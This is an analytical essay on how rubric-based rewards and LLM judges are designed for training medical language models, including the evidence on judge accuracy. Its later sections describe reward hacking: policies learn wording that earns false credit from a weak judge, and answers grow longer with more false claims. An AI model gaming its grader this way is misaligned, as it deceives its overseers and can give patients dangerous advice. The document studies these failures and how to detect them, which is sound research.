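Developers can use a rubric to grade the parts of a medical answer that have no answer key, but they have to combine the judge's verdicts on all the criteria into a single reward. Their formula determines how much reward an answer loses for failing to advise calling an ambulance, and whether a long, helpful explanation can make up for that omission.

### The weighted sum

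Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion a weight, w. The judge checks the answer, y, to a question, q, against each of the k criteria separately. It returns c = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and c = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r(q,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(q,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

An answer key is the special case of a single criterion with weight 1, where the fraction is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise.

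In longer rubrics, each criterion falls into one of four categories. Meeting an essential criterion earns 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall earns 0.9. Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for half an hour. A long reply explains that the pain could be a heart attack, suggests listing his medicines and advises him to see his doctor this week. A short reply says only "Call an ambulance now." The table shows how both replies score on an invented rubric.

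| Criterion | Category | Weight | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Suggests having a list of his medicines ready | Optional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Avoids telling him to drive himself to hospital | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

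The long reply misses only the essential point and still earns 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or 66%. The short reply earns the same, because the important and optional points together are worth as much as the essential one. Training on this reward therefore would not favor the reply that could save the man's life. Even a blank reply would earn 31%, because it avoids the pitfall.

A rubric from their own training data has the same weakness. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A reply that did the calculation well and then recommended all 780, about five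 times the reference dose, could earn 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 each for showing the steps and using the patient's data, which is 45% of the total.

### Letting the judge give one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues tested an alternative in which the judge combines the criteria into a single score. The judge reads the question, the answer and all the criteria with their categories, then rates the answer from 1 to 10. A program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

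An overall rating takes only one request to the judge per answer. Their medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so checking each criterion separately for 320,000 answers takes about 2.4 million requests instead of 320,000. The judge can also treat leaving out the ambulance as ruining an otherwise good reply, which a fixed sum cannot do. In their experiments, the overall rating produced better policies than the weighted sum, which they describe as potentially brittle. But a rating of 6 doesn't show which criteria the answer missed, so a developer who finds a dangerous answer with a high reward can't trace the error to a criterion or a weight.

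The judge may also make the same trade-offs as the weighted sum. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well judges use rubrics outside medicine, describes a coding case in which the judge noted that an answer failed a mandatory criterion but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Gunjal and colleagues tell their judge to give a lower score to an answer that violates several criteria, but they don't tell it to let one missed essential point outweigh everything else.

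### Vetoes and negative points

Under their instructions for writing rubrics, an answer without an essential point is "invalid". A veto would enforce this by setting the reward for any such answer to zero. In the chest pain example, the long reply would get 0 and the short one would keep its 66%.

A simple veto can stop the policy from learning, though. If every answer in a GRPO group misses an essential point, they all get zero and the policy can't learn from the differences between them. Subtracting 1 from the reward instead of setting it to zero avoids this. Since the weighted sum never exceeds 1, every answer that misses an essential point ranks below every complete one, but better incomplete answers still rank above worse ones. The safety penalty in the ProMedical project works similarly.

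The harder problem is deciding which criteria should have a veto, so that missing one removes the whole reward. About 31% of the criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset are essential, or roughly 2.4 per question. If each of these had a veto and a judge wrongly marked 5% of them as missed, about 11% of perfect answers would lose their reward. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions also allow a formatting requirement, such as stating "The final answer is (B)", to count as essential. It makes more sense to reserve the veto for omissions and errors that could seriously harm someone. *RubricBench* suggests separating hard constraints from soft ones, but doesn't test whether this produces a better policy.

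Negative points are the other common remedy, and HealthBench uses them. In GRPO, however, replacing a credit with a deduction does not by itself change training, because adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Deducting 0.9 for telling the man to drive therefore has exactly the same effect on the policy as crediting 0.9 for not telling him to. The blank reply's score falls from 31% to zero, but the other replies' scores fall by a corresponding amount.

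A deduction helps if it widens the gap between good and bad answers. Suppose the chest pain rubric also deducted 1.0 for failing to mention an ambulance. The long reply would fall to 0.9 ÷ 2.9, or 31%, and the short one would stay at 66%. Doubling the weight of the essential criterion would have the same effect on training. Deductions can also cover errors that no positive criterion describes, such as recommending aspirin to someone allergic to it, but only if whoever writes the rubric thinks of them in advance.

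### Physician-written and machine-written criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a model could write criteria as well as physicians do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and evaluated it on 1,000 others. The rubric-trained versions all used the judge's overall rating but differed in who wrote the criteria.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement | 20.4% |
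| Judge's 1–10 score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The most informative comparison is between the two signals that use an expert's reference answer. Turning that answer into a list of criteria raised the score from 31.7% to 35.9%. The list probably helps because it identifies which parts of the reference matter, so answers are penalized less for harmless differences.

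The machine-written and physician-written rubrics did about equally well here. The machine-written rubrics scored 1.1 points higher, but this is no evidence that a model writes better criteria. The paper gives no margin of error, and in a separate test of rubric design, what appears to be the same setup scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%, a difference of 1.3 points.

The result also doesn't show that developers can do without physicians, because the model wrote its criteria from HealthBench reference answers that clinicians had approved. Physicians still had to decide what a good answer would say, and the model then split it into parts. Without the references, the score fell by almost four points. However, GPT-4o's rubrics, also written without references, led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics. References may therefore become less necessary as rubric-writing models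 improve, at least for the kinds of question in HealthBench.

The choice of weights made little difference. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that removing the pitfalls had no effect because models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain. The wording of the pitfalls may be another reason. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection and has a weight of −1, but the weighted sum adds 0.9 when a pitfall criterion is met, as if meeting it were good. Unless someone rewords such a criterion, an answer gains points for leaving out the warning.

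An average over 1,000 conversations could also hide the benefit of good weights. If the weights prevented one fatal omission in every 200 answers, the average would barely change.

### What machine-written criteria leave out

The results in *RubricBench* are much less favorable to machine-written rubrics. The benchmark tests whether a judge picks the answer people preferred. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers to general questions about subjects such as coding and science. Its developers kept pairs that are easy to get wrong, for example because the worse answer is longer or sounds more confident. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. The table shows how often four of the judges chose correctly.

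| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. Longer lists of criteria didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with only two human-written criteria per question, compared with about 58% with a full machine-written rubric. The difference was largest on safety questions, where judges were right 25–39% of the time with machine-written rubrics and at least 88% of the time with human-written ones.

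In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The machine-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. A similar rubric for the earlier ibuprofen question would check the dose and penalize a reply that asked about kidney disease first.

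The best rubric-writing method recovered about 54% of the human criteria. Across methods, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of these may still have been useful, since annotators kept their lists short, but many strictly required things the user hadn't requested.

These results are compatible with the near-tie on HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues' best machine-written rubrics were written using a reference answer, while the judges in *RubricBench* had only the question. Their test also averages over ordinary conversations instead of selecting pairs likely to fool a judge. A rubric that misses half of what people care about can still improve a weak model, which has many obvious faults to correct. The missing criteria probably matter more once the policy has learned to meet the rest. This is a guess, since *RubricBench* contains no medical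 set and trains no policies.

### From doctors' corrections to general principles

Developers can combine the two approaches by having a model draft the criteria and physicians correct them. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group, did this for 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots. Three physicians first chose the better of two answers to each question. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7–20 criteria based on the majority's choice. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. They settled about three-quarters of the rubrics in the first round, and none took more than three rounds.

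Developers shouldn't simply reuse ordinary users' preferences, because individual physicians agreed with the original users' choices only 60–64% of the time. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions.

In total, 111 physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, which cost about $15,000. Each question took an average of 5.4 minutes and cost $2.16. If those hours include the initial choices, physicians looked at each question at least five times, for about a minute each time on average. Even if the hours cover only the corrections, each correction took about two minutes. That is far less than the half hour per pair of answers in the ProMedical project, though the tasks differ. A minute or two is enough to notice an obvious error but probably too little to look up a doubtful dose.

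Lyu and colleagues then condensed the patterns they found in the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles. These cover how urgent a question is, what kind of uncertainty it involves, whether the user is a professional, and which of 21 tasks it concerns. For example, one principle for questions that need a physical examination is to state the limits of remote advice and avoid a definite diagnosis. For a new question, GPT-5.1 picks the relevant labels, retrieves the matching principles, and turns them into specific criteria, without a physician having to see the question.

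Each kind of rubric was tested by using it to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. The first three trained versions in the table were trained on the same 7,034 questions, and the last added 16,872 more. The safety column comes from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, all | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% |
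| Machine drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% |
| Physician-corrected | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% |
| Made from principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 80.7% |
| Made from principles, more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 87.2% |

On HealthBench Hard, scores rose 16.0 points with the uncorrected draft rubrics and 17.7 with the physician-corrected ones. On the full benchmark, they rose 6.3 and 10.4 points, so the corrections helped more there. But the drafts already reflected the physicians' choices between answers, so we can learn little from this comparison about rubrics made without any clinical input. The drafts also led to a higher safety score than the corrected rubrics, which doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' argument that physicians' corrections make safety behavior more consistent.

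The main advantage of the principles is that they let developers use more questions. In another experiment, training on more distinct questions worked better than repeating fewer questions with the same amount of computing. By contrast, when Lyu and colleagues trained the model to imitate 9,000 answers written to satisfy HealthBench rubrics, its score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on held-out questions.

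The principles may succeed partly because they resemble HealthBench. Three of their four dimensions are urgency, uncertainty and the user's expertise, and HealthBench has a theme for each. A policy trained on the principles learns to do what HealthBench rewards, even though it never sees the benchmark's questions. This is fine if HealthBench's priorities are right, but the score can't show whether the principles work on problems that neither they nor HealthBench were designed to cover.

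### Keeping only what several models agree on

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu and colleagues) uses agreement between models instead of physicians' corrections. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each generate 20–30 criteria for a question. A fourth model groups criteria that mean the same thing, removes errors, and keeps a criterion only if all three models generated it. Each final rubric has at most ten of these criteria, plus two general ones about factual correctness and appropriateness, all weighted equally.

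Two medical experts compared these rubrics with ones from a single model, without knowing which was which. They rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the others. The comparison covered only 17 questions, and the experts judged whether each criterion was relevant, not whether the list was complete. Requiring unanimity makes omissions more likely, because a criterion about a rare but dangerous drug interaction is dropped if only one model proposes it. A wrong criterion can also be kept if all the models make the same mistake.

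The project also changes the scoring, so that each criterion earns +1 if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if the answer leaves it out, and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. Suppose a rubric for someone taking warfarin has criteria about painkillers to avoid, signs of bleeding, and what to do after a missed dose. One reply gets the painkillers and bleeding right but advises doubling the next dose, which is dangerous. Another is correct about painkillers and says nothing else. Yes-or-no scoring gives the first reply 67% and the second 33%, while the three-way score gives both 33%.

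This is better than rewarding the dangerous reply, and it removes the incentive to guess at every topic on the list. It also penalizes errors on any listed topic without anyone having to predict the specific mistake. But with equal weights, one correct statement about painkillers still cancels out the penalty for advising a double dose. Errors like that need a larger penalty or a veto.

Zhu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model as Lyu and colleagues. The final version adds the project's paired comparisons for groups with tied rewards. IFEval, in the last column, is a general test of whether a model follows instructions.

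| Version | HealthBench Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.3% | 87.3% |
| Rubrics from one model (three separate runs) | 23.6–26.0% | 80.6–82.8% |
| Agreed rubrics, yes-or-no scoring | 32.7% | 45.3% |
| Agreed rubrics, three-way scoring | 36.4% | 44.4% |
| With paired comparisons for ties | 39.0% | 74.7% |

Agreement seems to help on HealthBench Hard, but the last column is a reason for caution. Training on agreed rubrics cut the model's ability to follow instructions almost in half, and adding the paired comparisons restored most of it. Yet those comparisons affected only 90 of the run's roughly 15,500 groups (0.6%), probably too few to produce a 30-point improvement. More likely, separate training runs produced very different results by chance. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may also account for some of the differences on HealthBench Hard.

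Zhu and colleagues got 39.0% using agreement between models, while Lyu and colleagues got 22.9% using physician-corrected rubrics. This difference doesn't show that agreement between models is the better reward, because the training also differed. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped after about 20 updates, while the schedule of Zhu and colleagues allows for nearly 500, and the two groups used different training questions.

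### Changing the shape of the reward

Developers can also keep the criteria and change the formula that combines them. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, started from the heart-related questions in Gunjal and colleagues' dataset. To give GRPO more to learn from, they wanted a formula that would spread the rewards out. Their best version is:

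$$r = 20 \cdot \max(0,\ s - 0.5\rho)^{1.2} \cdot \left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 26}\right)$$

Here, s is the share of the available positive points the answer earned, ρ is the share of the possible deductions it incurred, and n is the number of criteria. An answer that earns 80% of the positive points and incurs half of the deductions has an adjusted score of 0.80 − 0.25, or 0.55. The power of 1.2 makes improvements near the top of the scale worth slightly more than those near the bottom. The last factor is a bonus for longer rubrics, which the researchers consider harder to satisfy.

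They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on 500 heart-related examples from HealthBench. Training with their reward raised its accuracy from 36.2% to 50.2%, compared with 39.6% for Gunjal and colleagues' weighted sum and 41.2% for the judge's overall rating. Each figure is uncertain by about 4 points either way. One model judged the answers in both training and testing, which may favor formulas that suit how that model scores.

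The bonus for long rubrics does not give difficult questions more influence on training under the version of GRPO that Ahmadi and colleagues use, although they attribute much of the improvement to that effect. All six answers to a question share the same rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number, which cancels when the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. The factor of 20 cancels for the same reason. Their other formula has no such bonus and did almost as well, at 49.8%.

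The weighted sum also gives partial credit, so partial credit can't explain the difference either. One possible cause is how pitfalls are scored. Ahmadi and colleagues' formulas deduct points for criteria with negative weights, but their version of the weighted sum credits 0.9 for a pitfall. If the pitfalls are worded as in the bicarbonate rubric, it would have rewarded answers for leaving out warnings. Repeating only the weighted-sum run with reworded pitfalls would test this.

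A clinician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 56 of the best model's answers. She rated one (1.8%) as unsafe, and the abstract highlights that fewer than 2% were. But she judged that eight (14.3%) could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. The most common fault was not asking for missing information, and five answers did not send the person to emergency care when they should have. A model can therefore score much better on its rubrics and still miss the point that should have counted most.

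### Criteria that change with the patient

A fixed rubric works for a single reply, but in a consultation the right advice depends on what the patient says next. If the person asking about ibuprofen mentions kidney disease, a criterion that rewards giving the standard dose becomes harmful. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes a training system in which both the patient and the criteria can vary.

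The simulated patient has a medical history based on real, anonymized records, along with a personality and a social background. One patient might resist expensive treatment, while another says little unless asked. One part of the simulator writes the patient's replies, another checks them against the history, and a third decides when to end the conversation. The checking matters for the reward because smaller models playing the patient tended to reveal details that nobody had requested, and a policy that receives those details without asking gains little reward from learning to ask for them.

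A separate model writes the rubric for each case. To train it, medical experts first set out what to assess, such as the accuracy of the diagnosis, the logic of the questions and the empathy of the replies. Language models proposed criteria, and the experts selected those that fitted each case and gave them weights from −10 to 10. Language models then expanded this set. Once trained, the rubric model can write criteria during the policy's training, taking into account the patient the policy is talking to.

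The developers report that its criteria matched those of the experts 92.7% of the time on 100 cases. This is a loose test, because two criteria counted as matching if GPT-4.1 classified them as assessing the same quality. "Recommends a safe dose of ibuprofen" and "Advises against ibuprofen" both assess treatment, but they would reward opposite answers. A stricter test would score the same answers with both sets of criteria and compare the rankings. *Rubricon* (2026) uses this test to assess machine-written rubrics on HealthBench and three other benchmarks.

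The finished model has 32 billion parameters and scored above 32% on HealthBench Hard, which only GPT-5 had done before. Lyu and colleagues report its score as 34.7%, slightly ahead of their own 30-billion-parameter model at 33.4%. The 32-billion-parameter model was also trained further on medical text and worked examples, so its score doesn't show how much the simulated patients or the changing criteria contributed. HealthBench also scores only one reply per conversation, so it can reward a model for asking a good question but can't test how the model uses the answer.

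## How judges err and how training exploits their errors

A program can't check most rubric criteria because it would have to recognize every acceptable way of meeting them. For example, an answer can tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance in thousands of ways, but "Some people with these symptoms call an ambulance" doesn't tell him to call one. Clinicians could see the difference, but they can't read hundreds of thousands of training answers, so developers use a language model as the judge. Every formula for adding up criteria uses the judge's verdicts without correcting them, so when a verdict wrongly gives an answer credit, training reinforces the wording that earned it.

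### How closely judges match physicians

When OpenAI compared GPT-4.1, its judge for HealthBench, with physicians, the judge reached a macro F1 of 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Physicians matched one another about as well.

Macro F1 is harder to score well on than simple agreement. Physicians mark most criteria as met, so a judge that always answers "met" agrees with them most of the time. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a project on a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench cases. Where the physicians agreed with each other, always answering "met" would have been right 85.2% of the time.

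Macro F1 scores each kind of verdict separately and averages the two scores. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives the formula, in which c is either "met" or "not met":

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}\right)$$

TP counts the cases where the judge and the physician both gave verdict c, FP those where only the judge did, and FN those where only the physician did. A judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.92 for that verdict and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is 0.46.

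The table shows Ren's results. The macro F1 values follow from the two error rates and the 85.2% share of met criteria.

| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Met criteria it rejects | Unmet criteria it credits | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 0% | 100% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 3.7% | 55.4% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 7.1% | 44.7% | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 16.0% | 32.1% | 0.70 |
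| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 19.3% | 30.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 29.9% | 18.1% | 0.64 |

Even macro F1 doesn't show which judge is safest to train against. Llama-4 Maverick has one of the two highest scores, yet it credits more than half of the criteria that physicians marked as not met. GPT-5 has the lowest score of the five judges but gives the least false credit. A policy gains nothing when the judge wrongly rejects an answer, but false credit rewards it for leaving something out. Ren chose GPT-OSS-120B as a compromise, partly because its overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians' rate.

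Results on other benchmarks vary. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested judges on 52 of the original HealthBench cases. The judges scored 0.667–0.674 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 against one another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, tested judges on 82,500 verdicts from two groups of physicians. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759, the much smaller Qwen3-8B 0.777, and a judge developed for the task 0.826. A large general model is therefore not always the best judge, and training a judge for the task can help.

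Agreeing with physicians as well as they agree with one another is weak evidence that a judge is correct. Physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, usually one against one, so any verdict from the judge matches at least one of them. Small disagreements over individual criteria also add up over a whole answer. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on about three-quarters of the criteria, but their total scores for an answer differed by an average of 0.235 out of a maximum of 1.

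A majority vote gives a firmer standard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compares its judge with the majority vote of three senior physicians on 159 answers. But the judge can pass by reaching the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, which means doing as well as one of the weaker physicians.

The bigger problem is that a judge repeats its mistakes. Different physicians tend to make different mistakes, and a policy can't learn to exploit a mistake that won't recur. But during training, one model usually grades every answer. If it accepts "seek care if you're worried" as advice to call an ambulance, it will probably do so for chest pain, stroke and severe bleeding, and the policy will learn to write that sentence. A judge could therefore be much easier to exploit than a physician even if it makes no more errors.

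### Choosing between two answers

Reward models and judges can choose the better of two answers instead of checking criteria. Med-RewardBench, the medical-image benchmark by Ding and colleagues, compares 32 models' choices with those of its three general practitioners.

OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, at 68.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best openly available model, Qwen2-VL-72B, reached 65.3%. Models built for medicine scored only 51–58%, so medical training had not made them good judges. A reward from o1 would have favored the answer the doctors rejected in almost a third of pairs.

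These figures probably understate how well current judges handle written answers. All the models can read images, and a wrong choice may come from misreading a scan rather than misjudging the text. Ding and colleagues also kept only questions that most of five small models got wrong, and the models they tested date from 2023 to 2025.

Ding and colleagues tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter judge with 10,000 further examples. Supervised training raised its agreement from 52.2% to 57.5%, and DPO raised it to 54.9%. Each figure is uncertain by about 3 points, so the DPO gain could be due to chance. The DPO data also contained no doctors' choices. They labeled a large model's answer as better than a small model's, which may teach a judge to recognize the large model's style.

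### Measuring exploitation during training

Agreement tests use answers that have not been optimized for the judge's score. Mahmoud and colleagues instead tested policies after hundreds of updates on a judge's rewards. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with machine-written rubrics, varying only the judge that set the reward. One copy had a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other had a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

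At regular checkpoints, a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics as the training judge. The panel's grades did not affect training. If the training judge's scores rise much faster than the panel's, the policy is probably learning to score well with that judge specifically.

To quantify this, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. It is the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject, weighted by the points each criterion carries:

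$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Both sums run over every criterion of 300 test questions, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint t but not at the previous one, 25 updates earlier. J is 1 if all three reference judges reject the criterion. Suppose the policy gains credit for 20 equally weighted criteria between two consecutive checkpoints, and all three reference judges reject eight of them. The exploitation rate is then 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

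Counting only new credits separates what training taught the policy from what the starting model already did. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion keeps the estimate low, since a criterion that only two reject doesn't count.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Unearned credit before training, as a share of all criteria | 10.3% | 4.8% |
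| Exploitation rate | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3% at step 200 | 31.9% at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. A matching experiment on science questions showed the same contrast between judges.

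A rising rate alone doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting its judge more often, because the rate would also rise if genuine improvements ran out while the number of false credits stayed the same. The reward curves make exploitation a more convincing explanation, because the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off.

As a separate check, GPT-4.1 graded the models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The starting model scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell by about 1.5 points. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but their scores give about 19%. The policy still finished well above its starting score, so training past step 200 erased only part of the earlier gain. The team ran each setup only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

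The panel consists of models, not clinicians, and its verdicts may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts covering 100 questions. Panel members had macro F1 scores of 0.797–0.809, compared with 0.802 for GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, and 0.763 for GPT-4o-mini, the weak one. The strong judge therefore agreed with experts about as well as the panel did, and some of its 15–21% may be cases where the panel was wrong. An ordinary agreement test also reveals little about how exploitable a judge is. The weak judge scored only about 4 points below the strong one, yet its exploitation rate ended at least three times as high.

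### How answers earn credit they don't deserve

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits from their medical and science runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. The table gives an invented medical example of each type of failure.

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen and have black stools checked today | "Black stools can mean bleeding, so see a doctor today." |
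| Implies the point without stating it | 34.6% | Warns that both of the user's cold remedies contain paracetamol | "Read the labels and never exceed the recommended dose." |
| Makes a related point instead | 29.4% | Tells a user with a severe allergic reaction to inject adrenaline at once | "Take an antihistamine at once and watch your breathing." |

All three answers sound responsible, but the first user keeps taking a drug that may be causing the bleeding, the second may take a double dose of paracetamol, and the third delays the treatment that matters most.

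The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of failures was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the failures come from grading with rubrics in general rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. However, language models explained and sorted the failures, so the stable mix may partly reflect how those models describe errors.

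Clearer instructions may not solve the problem. The judges already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, yet skipping a required part was their most common specific error, accounting for about a third of all cases. Rubric writers could split "stop ibuprofen and get checked today" into two criteria, so that the answer in the table would earn credit only for the second. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test splitting criteria, and it wouldn't help with answers that only imply a point.

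Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, studied a more extreme error, in which the judge gives credit for something the answer does not contain at all. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) and whether the schedule depends on the region. The criterion requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

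One experiment tested how often judges credit content that is missing. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, removing everything that met it. If the judges were checking for that content, nearly all the credit should have disappeared. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini, a newer small judge, credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic sentences, GPT-4o-mini credited 93.1% of the answers and GPT-5.4-mini credited 95.0%.

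The required content therefore affected the judge's decisions, but much less than it should have. The figures depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 edited the answers, because if it left a hint of the required advice, the judge may have had some reason to keep the credit. Some of the original credits may also have been false, in which case there was nothing to remove.

One false credit can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose three answers each score 0.5, while a fourth scores 0.6 because the judge gave it 0.2 for a question that the answer doesn't contain. The group's mean is 0.525, so training makes the fourth answer more probable. Without the false credit, it would score 0.4 against a mean of 0.475, and training would make it less probable.

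### What the rubric leaves out

A perfect judge would still reward bad answers if the rubric omitted something important. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues used the same three reference models to compare the policy trained with the strong judge against its starting model, both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won on 85.8% of medical questions when the reference models used the rubric, but the starting model won on 78.4% when they did not.

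The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and it contained more factual claims and more false ones.

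The likely explanation is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every false statement it might make. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating fell slightly.

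The judges' instructions probably exaggerate the drop in quality. They tell judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual correctness scale also counts errors instead of measuring their rate. One or two false claims earn a score of about 5, and five or more earn a 1. An answer almost three times as long will therefore score worse even if each claim is equally reliable. In a separate analysis, answers that included more of the content required by the criteria had more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

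The scale is defensible because extra false claims can still harm a patient, but the result depends on how much a reader minds length. No clinician made this comparison, and clinicians on the MOOVE platform tended to choose longer answers, so they might not share the models' strong preference for shorter ones.

Rubrics with more penalties may reduce the damage. On HealthBench questions, where about 22% of the rubric weight concerns errors or things to avoid, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and the safety rating was almost unchanged. Answers also grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. But the questions also differ, so this comparison can't establish that the penalties were the cause. A direct test would train two policies on the same questions, with and without criteria for false or irrelevant claims. A length penalty, like the one in HealthBench Professional,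 discourages padding but gives no signal about which claims are false.

### Spotting the problem before training ends

The training reward gives little warning that answers are getting worse. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was at or near its peak when training ended, even in runs where the panel's scores had already fallen. To detect such declines, developers need a second signal that the policy isn't learning to raise.

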